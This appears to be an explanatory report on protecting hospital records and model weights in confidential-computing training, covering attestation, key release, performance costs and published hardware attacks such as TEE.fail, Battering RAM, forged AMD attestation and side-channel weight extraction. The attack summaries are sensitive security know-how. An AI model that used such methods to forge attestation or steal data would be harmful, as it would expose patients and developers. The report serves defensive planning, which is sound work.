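Published accounts disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes it as encrypted. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. NVIDIA's documents fit the second account better. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe data being decrypted as it enters the GPU's protected memory. They also mention keys for "GPU memories" without explaining what those keys encrypt, which may have caused some of the confusion.

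NVIDIA states that another Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to probe it, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantees. A project should assume that data in an H100's or B200's memory is unencrypted and protected by a hardware barrier.

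Whether NVLink traffic is encrypted depends on the GPU generation and the driver. Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, leaves it unencrypted, for performance reasons according to NVIDIA, so someone who tapped the links might see weights and gradients. Blackwell has special circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic, but software support came later. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. A later post confirms that eight B200s work with full NVLink encryption under driver 590. The project should therefore check the exact driver and firmware versions against NVIDIA's compatibility list before renting anything.

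A newer method, trusted I/O, would let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly, without bounce buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell, but it also needs support from the processor and the system software. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still used bounce buffers on both generations, and trusted I/O was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026. NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

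There are fewer options outside NVIDIA. Schambach and colleagues name Graphcore's IPUs as another accelerator with a TEE, and Gu and colleagues cite research on adding TEEs to other AI chips. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a workaround for accelerators without one. The project attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE and blocks everyone else from using it. The paper warns that this is "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. A small model may not need an accelerator. Chrapek and colleagues generated text with language models of up to 70 billion weights entirely on Intel processors, but they did not train the models this way.

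The *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists several features that don't work in confidential mode, including splitting one GPU among several users and GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different machines exchange data without going through the main processors. NVIDIA also advises leaving the driver's persistence mode on. Otherwise the driver may shut down between jobs and destroy the session keys, and the GPU then has to be reset before it can make new ones.

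### Building a program that everyone can trust

The hardware can prove which program is running, but not that the program is safe. The AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic designed their system to run finished models, but their advice on building the software applies equally to training.

The hospitals and the developer should all be able to read the source code, which is a problem if the developer wants to keep its model's architecture secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's solution is a generic loader that contains no secrets. It receives the architecture and weights as encrypted data and decrypts them inside the TEE. A training program could work the same way, as long as the architecture file can only describe layers and connections. If the file can contain arbitrary code, reviewing the rest of the program gives the hospitals little assurance.

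The team then puts the program into an image, a package with everything the virtual machine needs to start. Every extra library adds code that could contain a flaw, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program requires. PyTorch, a common training library, still requires a lot of code, but the team can leave out editors, download tools, remote access and network services.

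Next, the hospitals must check that the finished image matches the source code they read. A developer who builds the image alone could add unreviewed code, and an attacker who breaks into the build machine could do the same without the developer's knowledge. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which tools for building SGX programs came over an unencrypted web connection, so anyone who intercepted it could have inserted malware.

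With a reproducible build, Hospital A doesn't have to trust whoever builds the image. The same source code must always produce the same file, bit for bit. The developer builds the image and publishes its hash, and Hospital A builds it again on its own computer. If the two hashes match, the developer hasn't added anything that isn't in the source code. Getting them to match can be tedious because ordinary tools insert dates, put files in varying orders and fetch the latest versions of libraries. Every step has to be reproducible, including compiling the program and packaging the image.

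If the team can't achieve this, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source code, or the project can use an image that an outside organisation has already built and checked. Both options require more trust. A matching hash doesn't help if all parties use the same infected compiler, so they still need to vet their tools.

### Attestation and key release

Before Hospital A hands over the key to its records, it needs evidence that the approved image is running on genuine hardware. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the image and the startup software, called measurements. A key management service (KMS) compares them with the values that the hospital has approved. The following exchange is based on Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with a random number and a GPU report added:

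1. The KMS sends the TEE a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TEE makes a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves its protected memory.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and the temporary public key. The GPU signs a separate report on its identity, firmware and settings.
4. The TEE sends both reports to the KMS.
5. The KMS checks that the signatures come from genuine chips, that their certificates are still valid, and that the random number is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements and settings with the approved values.
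6. If everything matches, the KMS encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The TEE decrypts the data key with its private key and can then decrypt the records.

All these messages pass through the cloud operator's machine. The operator can block them, but it can't read the data key because it doesn't have the TEE's private key. The public key has to be inside the signed report. If the TEE sent it separately, the operator could replace it with its own public key, and the KMS would encrypt the data key for the operator. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

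Each owner in the hospital project should run this exchange separately. The three hospitals each encrypt their records with a different data key, and the developer encrypts its starting weights with a fourth. If Hospital B hasn't approved the image, its 3,000 records stay encrypted, whatever the others decide. An owner can also store its encrypted data key next to the data, so that its KMS holds only the master key that decrypts the data key.

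NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* divides the work of the KMS among several services. A key broker receives the reports and passes them to an attestation service, which compares them with a list of approved values. The attestation service can ask NVIDIA or Intel to check the evidence from their own chips. The broker then issues a token that the TEE exchanges for the key. Whoever controls the list of approved values decides which programs get the keys, so the hospitals shouldn't leave that list to the developer or the cloud company.

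### Where to keep the keys

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS that holds the keys to a model's weights. The same reasoning applies to the keys to the hospitals' records.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own KMS | Easy to set up; may already support attestation | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the customer's account, may be able to get the keys |
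| A machine that the owner controls | Someone who takes over the cloud account can't change the rules | The owner has to secure the machine and its connection, and check the reports correctly |
| Inside a TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, and a restart may destroy the key |

The cloud's own KMS is the most convenient option, but an attacker who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, look up which key protects them, edit the key's policy to allow access, and decrypt them. The TEE can't prevent this because it plays no part in the process. The cloud company also runs the KMS, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the company able to bypass the policy. This defeats much of the purpose of confidential computing for hospitals that want to keep the cloud company out.

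Running the key management service (KMS) on the owner's machine keeps the keys from the cloud company, but it is easy to get wrong. If the KMS checks a signature incorrectly and accepts a forged attestation report, the attacker gets the key without breaking the hardware.

Keeping the KMS inside a TEE protects the key best, and RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require it. But some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the KMS may have to keep running to hold the key in its encrypted memory. In that case, the project needs a plan for power failures.

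Each hospital should probably keep its key on a machine of its own, using an existing KMS product that supports attestation rather than writing its own. It can keep the KMS disconnected except when a training run starts or restarts, the only times the run needs its keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for especially risky models, but those brief connections make it practical here too. The KMS should also log every request, including those it refuses.

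### Configuration errors

One of the most damaging mistakes is to write a strict key policy and then let too many people edit it, which can expose data even if the chips have no flaws. If the developer's administrator can change the policy for Hospital A's key, that administrator can effectively decrypt Hospital A's records, as can anyone who steals the administrator's password. Only the hospital should be able to change the policy, and it should require two people to approve each change and store the log of changes where neither of them can delete it.

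Another mistake is to leave an old image on the approved list. Suppose the team discovers in May that the April image has a bug that lets an outsider run code inside it. The team approves a corrected image but forgets to remove the old one. An attacker then starts the April image on genuine hardware. Because its measurements are still on the list, the KMS releases the key, and the attacker uses the bug to steal the records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. When the team replaces an image or firmware version, it should also remove the old one from the list.

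Debug mode can also undo the protection. It lets programmers inspect a running program, so a TEE in debug mode no longer keeps its data secret from the host. NVIDIA's GPUs also have a development mode that leaves encryption on but exposes performance counters, which could reveal what the program is doing. Both modes are acceptable on a test system with artificial records, but the KMS for the real records must reject any report that shows either one. It should also require a GPU report, because a confidential virtual machine can be connected to a GPU with confidential mode switched off.

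Data can also leave through the program's ordinary output. A program that only answers questions never has to release the weights, but a training program produces new weights and writes checkpoints and logs along the way. A checkpoint saved unencrypted to cloud storage gives the cloud company the whole model. The training program should encrypt every checkpoint inside the TEE, with a key that only an approved image can obtain, and encrypt the final weights for whoever is entitled to them. Logs should contain only aggregates such as the average loss. Error messages need special attention because software often prints the record that caused the error.

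NVIDIA makes the user responsible for network connections and storage outside its confidential container system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a program that fails to check certificates could connect to an attacker posing as the key management service (KMS). Encrypted files still need some protection, since a thief can keep them until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption.

The team can test most of this before any real records arrive. It should try to obtain a key with an image that differs by one byte, an image removed from the list, debug mode switched on, an old report, and a GPU in ordinary mode. Every request to the KMS should fail. The team should then search the disks, logs and network traffic for a distinctive fake patient name planted in the test data.

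### How much slower training becomes

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured training on a machine with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor using TDX. They ran each workload with and without confidential computing on the same hardware. The workloads included a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them.

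| Model and number format | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The paper's headline range for training, 10 to 13%, excludes the 24% figure. The 16-bit version of the dense model was faster in both modes, so there was no reason to use 8-bit training on this machine.

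Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. NVLink encryption reduced the bandwidth for direct transfers by about 11 to 18%. How much this matters depends on how often the GPUs have to wait for each other. Hopper's eight-GPU mode avoids this slowdown only by leaving the traffic unencrypted.

These results also cover only one machine. Without GPUDirect RDMA, data moving between machines has to pass through both main processors and the slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this, so planners of a project that needs dozens of machines shouldn't rely on the 13% figure.

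Suppose training the dense 41-billion-weight model takes 100 hours on eight B200s in ordinary mode, or 800 GPU-hours. In confidential mode with 16-bit numbers, it would take about 113 hours, or 906 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, the cost rises from $4,000 to $4,530. Attestation adds very little time. In *PAL\*M*'s tests (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), the hardware took about one second to produce its attestation reports.

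Saving checkpoints also adds a little time. At 14 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint of this model is 574 GB, or about 72 GB per GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 52 GB per second for ordinary transfers to the GPU. For confidential transfers, they report about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another. If copying from the GPU runs at similar speeds and training stops during the copy, each checkpoint takes 7 to 20 seconds instead of 1.4. Hourly checkpoints would add 10 to 35 minutes to the whole run. The engineers' time will probably cost more than the extra computing.

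The hospitals' diagnostic network is much smaller and would fit on one GPU, so NVLink doesn't matter. Confidential mode slows its training mainly by adding about 12 microseconds to each command the main processor sends to start a GPU operation. If a training step contains 200 such commands, it takes 2.4 milliseconds longer. With batches of 50, one pass over the 10,000 records takes 200 steps, and ten passes take 2,000, which adds about five seconds in total. That could be a large percentage of a very short run, but the delay would be too short for anyone to notice.

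### Running the finished model

Results vary much more for inference (using a trained model). The table shows how much throughput each system lost, measured in tokens per second.

| Source | Hardware | Workload | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Model with 229 billion weights, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Same model, 256-token answers | 14% |
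| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 63% for single requests, 35% for batches of 64 |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 | 4 to 8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor with TDX | Llama 2 7B | 6 to 11% |

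The software explains much of the difference. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token may require nearly 200 separate commands to the GPU. In a synthetic test, Asad and Grunseid sent 181 commands one by one. A step took 2,644 microseconds in ordinary mode and 6,358 in confidential mode. They then used a CUDA graph, which records all the commands in advance and sends them as a single package. This nearly eliminated the difference, with a step taking 2,500 microseconds in ordinary mode and 2,589 in confidential mode.

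Standard serving software also copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed most of the remaining loss on a single GPU. A team that measures a 35% loss should therefore check its software before buying more GPUs.

Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX slowed inference by 12 to 24% when a model ran across both processors of a two-processor machine. This was partly because the connection between the processors is encrypted and partly because the TDX drivers couldn't keep data close to the processor using it.

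Performance is also harder to investigate in confidential mode. The GPU's usual profiling tools don't work, because they could leak protected data, and one of its standard timers becomes unreliable. Asad and Grunseid found that some software uses this timer to choose the fastest version of an operation, so it may choose a slower one. The team should tune its training script in ordinary mode with artificial data, then measure the total time in confidential mode.

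### Proving which data went into a model

Ordinary attestation shows which program is running. A hospital or regulator may also want proof that a particular model came from a particular dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M to provide this for language models, using TDX and an H100. For a fine-tuning run, PAL\*M hashes the starting model, the training settings, the dataset and the finished model. The processor then signs a report containing these hashes and the evidence from the GPU. Hospital A could hash its own file and check that the same hash appears in the report, without seeing anyone else's data.

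If the dataset fits in the TEE's memory, the program can hash it once as it loads. Larger datasets stay on a disk that the host controls, and training reads records from it in random order. The host could supply one version of a record when PAL\*M computes the hash and another during training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order.

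Multiplication has this property. Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and PAL\*M keeps only the remainder after dividing their product by 11. The product is 105, which leaves 6, and multiplying in any other order gives the same result. If the host swaps the last record for one with the hash 8, the product is 120, which leaves 10. PAL\*M actually uses an enormous prime instead of 11, so that finding another dataset with the same result is infeasible. Each hash also covers the record's position in the file, so the host can't return a different record from the one the program requested.

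Hashing every record separately takes time. With the dataset in memory, PAL\*M took 339 minutes to compute statistics on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, which is almost exactly as long as without hashing. With the dataset on disk, the time rose from 332 to 577 minutes, an increase of 74%. The paper reports this overhead as 42.5%, which is the extra time as a share of the new total. Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead below 11% for common operations such as training, because these involve so much other computation. The hospitals' 10,000 records would probably fit in memory, so hashing them would add almost no time.

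A matching hash proves that the program used exactly that file, but not that the diagnoses in it are correct or that the patients gave permission. It also doesn't show whether other training runs used the file, so Hospital A still has to rely on key release to stop the developer from using its records for a second model.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The developer also wants to control where its weights go. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for stating the conditions under which a model's weights may be decrypted. As Pogorelec (2026) describes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer signs the conditions and sends out encrypted weights. A key broker then runs an exchange much like the one above, checking the processor and, if the conditions require it, the GPU before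 releasing the key.

The developer can withdraw access later, which should stop the broker from releasing the key again but can't by itself erase weights that a machine has already decrypted. The approved program would have to delete them or keep requesting permission to continue.

The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing all 91 tests confirms the logic of the protocol, but a team still has to test the exchange on the machine it plans to use. Even then, as Pogorelec notes, the team can't tell from a valid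 signature whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from a chip.

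## Judging attacks on the protected hardware

The key exchange is secure only if attackers can't extract the chips' secrets, and researchers have repeatedly extracted them. How much an attack matters to the hospitals depends mainly on the access it requires. A stranger who rents part of the same server, an administrator at the cloud company and a technician who can open the case have very different levels of access. The hardware attacked also matters, because some of the most striking results come from small boards or ordinary graphics cards, which lack the protections of a confidential data-centre machine.

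### Neighbours on the same server

Cloud companies may rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory but also uses the server's main memory, where one GPU's traffic can delay another's. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used this delay to spy on a language model running on a neighbouring GPU. Their program had no special privileges and only timed its own memory reads. The timings predicted the length of the model's answers with a rank correlation of 0.99. If a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, the timings also indicated whether it had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

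The leak appeared only when the model kept moving data to main memory, as some large models do when they don't fit on the GPU. A production serving system with short bursts of traffic leaked too little to detect, and the full attack failed on about a third of freshly started models. Confidential mode would encrypt the traffic, but the encrypted traffic would still compete for the same memory, so encryption may not prevent the leak.

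Two cooperating programs can also use the delays to send messages at 20 bits per second. At that speed, a malicious training program could pass a 256-bit decryption key to another program on the same server in 13 seconds, but sending 14 GB of weights would take about 177 years. The hospitals can avoid the problem by renting the whole server. On a shared server, Song and colleagues found that putting the customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

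### An operator who controls the host

Confidential virtual machines are supposed to keep out the host's operator, but the host still decides when they run, helps set up their memory, and can send them interrupts, which make a processor pause its current work and handle something else. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that abuse these powers. Some of the fixes below come from AMD's bulletin on malicious microcode, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, and *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server maker Thomas-Krenn.

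| Attack | What a malicious host could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heckler and WeSee | Corrupt the virtual machine by sending it interrupts | Stricter separation inside the virtual machine |
| CacheWarp | Return part of the virtual machine to an earlier state | Microcode update |
| EntrySign | Load its own microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions | Microcode and firmware updates, which the attestation report can confirm |
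| RMPocalypse | Tamper with the table that records who owns each page of memory | Firmware updates for Zen 3 to Zen 5 processors, where available |
| Fabricked | Misroute data inside the processor as the machine starts | AMD has released or planned updates for a routing flaw on some Zen 5 chips |

After such an update, the attestation report normally shows a higher version number, and the hospitals can require that number before they release a key. This works only if an attacker can't forge the number.

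### Forged version numbers on EPYC Milan

AMD tried to prevent such forgery with a chain of hashes. Each chip contains a secret root seed, which it hashes repeatedly to derive the key that signs its reports. The newer the firmware, the fewer times the seed is hashed before the firmware receives it. For example, version 5 might get the seed after one hash, version 4 after two and version 3 after three. Someone who breaks version 3 can hash its value again to get the one for version 2, but can't undo a hash to get the one for version 4. The attacker can therefore sign only reports that list version 3 or older.

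Shen and Qin recovered the root seed from an EPYC 7413, a processor from the Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor under old firmware. The chip stopped them from reading the memory that holds the seed but didn't properly stop them from writing to it, and that was enough to work out the seed. With it, they could sign an attestation report for any firmware version. The attack used only software, so an administrator could carry it out without opening the case.

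AMD disagrees about how serious this is. It explains in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that it blocked the first step in 2021 and that the step doesn't work on modern firmware. It told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. But a host's owner can put the old firmware back, extract the seed and then install the latest version, after which the machine will look up to date. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, AMD's EPYC 7003 series, so the simplest precaution is to refuse those processors.

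### Why encrypted memory can still leak

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the ciphertext depends on the data, the key and the physical address. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, it produces the same ciphertext both times.

Suppose a program uses one memory location to hold each patient's smoking status in turn, and an observer sees the ciphertexts 7F, 7F, 2C and 7F. The observer knows at once that the first, second and fourth patients have the same status. If the observer happens to know that the first patient doesn't smoke, the other three follow. (Real ciphertexts cover 16 bytes at a time, so this works only when the whole block has few likely values. A block of eight 16-bit model weights has far too many.)

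An older version of Intel's SGX for personal computers changed the encryption at every write, so the same value looked different each time it was written. Intel dropped this for servers to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

Host software has been able to exploit the repetition on AMD machines. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, the 2024 attack HyperTheft extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. CipherSteal (2025) used such channels to steal the inputs of neural networks in TEEs. AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext from the host's software and keep the host from reading the virtual machine's performance counters, another source of leaks.

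Timing and memory access patterns are harder to hide. The host may be able to run a virtual machine one instruction at a time and watch which parts of memory it uses. A typical training step does nearly the same arithmetic for every patient, but data preparation often doesn't. If a script runs an extra routine for patients with cancer, the host might be able to count those patients. The hospitals should therefore prepare their own data and send records of a fixed size. They should also test their program for such leaks. SNPeek, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, analyses side channels in privacy applications on confidential virtual machines.

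### TEE.fail

*Poster: TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack on servers that became public in October 2025. The attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker observe the traffic. Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, that such traffic reveals which addresses a protected program uses. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly by buying second-hand. They were also the first to attack DDR5, the memory in current servers. They controlled the host's operating system, which helped them steer and time the victim's memory accesses.

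Their main target was the small Intel-signed program that holds a machine's top-level attestation key. To sign something, this program looks up entries in a small table, and a secret number determines which ones. The researchers matched the ciphertext of each lookup with the ciphertext of the table's entries. If a table has 16 entries, each lookup reveals 4 bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. The researchers could compute the signing key from that number after observing a single signature.

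The machines had every update, and Intel's verification system rated them "UpToDate", its best status, so the hospitals couldn't have rejected them by requiring newer firmware. An attacker with the key can sign a report that lists the approved image, the latest firmware and debug mode switched off, and includes the attacker's own public key. Requiring a fresh random number doesn't help because the attacker can sign a new report that includes it. Hospital A's key management service (KMS) would then encrypt its data key for the attacker, who could decrypt all 1,000 records on an ordinary computer. If the KMS accepts reports from any genuine chip, the attacker could use any vulnerable Intel server and wouldn't need physical access to the machine that trains the model.

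GPU attestation failed along with the processor's, even though nobody extracted a key from a GPU. The GPU's report shows only that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The project relies on the approved software in the virtual machine to connect to that GPU and send it the work, and the processor's report shows that this software is running. If the processor's report is forged, there is no evidence that the GPU is doing the job. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own and ran the workload without a TEE.

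The researchers also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. AMD's ciphertext hiding keeps out the host's software, but not a device on the memory bus. Unmitigated Risk also lists AMD attestation keys among the results, but the poster reports only application keys for AMD. Even without an attestation key, an attacker at the data centre might therefore steal the keys that protect the training program's network connections.

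Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update. Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory preceded TEE.fail. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, also reads ciphertext passively and builds a dictionary of repeated values. Battering RAM is an active attack that makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location. If the processor has assigned address 5 to the hospitals' program and address 9 to the attacker, but both point to location 5, the attacker can reach the hospitals' data through address 9.

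An earlier attack, BadRAM (2024), did this by making a memory module report twice its real size. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, such as a check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM defeats these defences by creating the duplicate while the machine is running, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, put the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap together.

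| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Protected hardware | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the device does | Reads ciphertext | Redirects addresses | Reads ciphertext |
| What it gives the attacker | Attestation keys | Access to protected memory, and attestation keys on SGX | Attestation keys on Intel, application keys on AMD |
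| Software or firmware fix | None | None | None |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 3rd Generation Xeon processors as the targets of the two DDR4 attacks, and the 4th and 5th Generations and Xeon 6 as the targets of TEE.fail. Some newer Xeons have a mode that checks memory integrity cryptographically. Intel (2025) recommends it as additional protection against duplicate addresses, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who only reads memory, as in TEE.fail.

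### Do physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks are outside their threat models. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel points to a 2021 document that already excluded attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM, and it declined to give them entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers agree no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM.

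The companies do respond to some physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on the company's security processor that requires physical access. AMD considers the attack out of scope but released firmware against it in December 2025.

Chuang and colleagues object that people often use TEEs because they don't want to trust whoever runs the machine. They tested BuilderNet, a system in the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that handles millions of dollars a month, and showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit from them undetected. Cloud providers have the easiest physical access to the hardware, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as a way to keep them from seeing what their customers compute.

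The chipmakers did exclude these attacks years ago, so TEE.fail didn't break a written promise. But a customer who reads only that the technology shuts out the cloud operator will expect more than it delivers. Confidential computing can protect the hospitals from administrators who work remotely and from malware on the host, but they depend on the cloud company's locks, cameras and supervision of its staff for protection against a person who can reach the memory slots. If they don't trust the company to provide these, confidential computing on its machines is the wrong solution.

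### Stealing weights from GPUs

The attacks so far mostly target the main processor, but weights are on the GPU most of the time. An attacker might look for them on the connection between the GPU and the processor, in the GPU's memory, or in the signals the GPU gives off.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network without loss just by observing its PCIe traffic. Confidential mode encrypts that connection, but Jain and colleagues warn that hardware probing could still recover the unencrypted weights from the GPU's main memory. They don't demonstrate this on a GPU in confidential mode. Their defence scatters and shuffles the weights so that a copy of the raw memory is hard to interpret. They say this makes theft harder but doesn't guarantee secrecy. They designed it only for finished models.

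Other researchers measure electromagnetic signals or power consumption, which vary slightly with the numbers a chip is processing. In correlation power analysis, the attacker records these signals while the chip runs the model on known inputs. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how the signal should vary from input to input, then keeps the value whose predictions best match the recordings.

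Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, used this method to extract weights from Tensor Cores, the circuits in NVIDIA GPUs that perform most of the computation in modern AI. The network had only two layers and ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with an exposed GPU chip, used in robots and other devices. In a separate exploratory test, they detected signals related to a language model's weights from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, at a distance of 100 cm and through glass. Neither device is a protected data-centre system, and the second test did not come close to extracting a whole model. But Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief doesn't always need the whole model, because when a developer adapts a public model with a low-rank adapter, only the much smaller adapter is secret.

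In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues asked how hard it would be to extract every layer of a model. They simulated an attacker who could measure the signal without noise and counted the recordings needed to build a copy about as accurate as the original. They included an encryption key for comparison.

| Target | Layers | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
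| Simple image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number rises exponentially with depth, while the total number of weights seems to matter little. One reason is that the data varies less in deeper layers, so different guesses about a weight lead to similar predictions. Another is rounding. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is 8.0078. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which the chip added.

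Recovering the exact weights was much harder still, and could take more than 150,000 recordings even for simple networks. A little noise made attacks up to a hundred times harder. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required over ten million recordings. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that full, exact extraction under realistic conditions remains unsolved. Their simulations concern small devices that an attacker can hold. A large GPU that does many calculations at once should be harder to attack.

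This method is harder to use during training because the weights change at every step and the attacker normally doesn't know the records. It is a greater concern for a finished model that answers millions of requests on someone else's premises. An attacker targeting the training project could get the weights much more easily by forging an attestation report.

### What the project should do

A valid attestation report still makes it difficult for an ordinary administrator to run the wrong program. It no longer proves by itself that the program is running on the chip named in the report, that the GPU is doing the work, or that the machine is in a secure building. On EPYC Milan, it doesn't prove the firmware version either. The hospitals and the developer need other evidence for these points.

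Each processor has a unique number, and the chipmaker's certificate ties the processor's attestation key to that number. Suppose the rented machine's number is 4471 and an attacker has stolen the key from machine 9023. The attacker can forge almost everything in an attestation report, but the report will still identify machine 9023. If Hospital A's key management service (KMS) releases keys only to machine 4471, it will reject the forged report.

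The hospitals need a trustworthy source for these numbers. AMD can issue cloud companies signing keys that identify the company, but on Milan these keys depend on the same root seed. For Intel machines, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes signed statements of who owns a particular machine. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel moderator Benny_Intel announced a first tool that extracts the machine identities for these statements.

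Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation certify its own Intel, AMD or Arm machines and adds about 5 milliseconds to each check. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of where machines are. Its members may have to witness a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition. The related *Proof of Cloud* (2025) ties the virtual machine to a separate security chip in the host. Sakurai criticises this method for adding another component that an attacker could break.

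A certificate of ownership helps the hospitals only if they trust the owner. They should ask the cloud company who can open the server, who repairs it, whether anyone records these visits, and where the processors came from. The processors' origin matters because an attacker could have stolen a key from one months before the company bought it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, a user named Elod asked how to rule this out and had received no reply as of November 2025. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's attestation data when it enters service. If the hospitals don't trust the cloud company's answers, they could rent a locked cage in a data centre and require two of the hospitals to be present whenever someone opens it.

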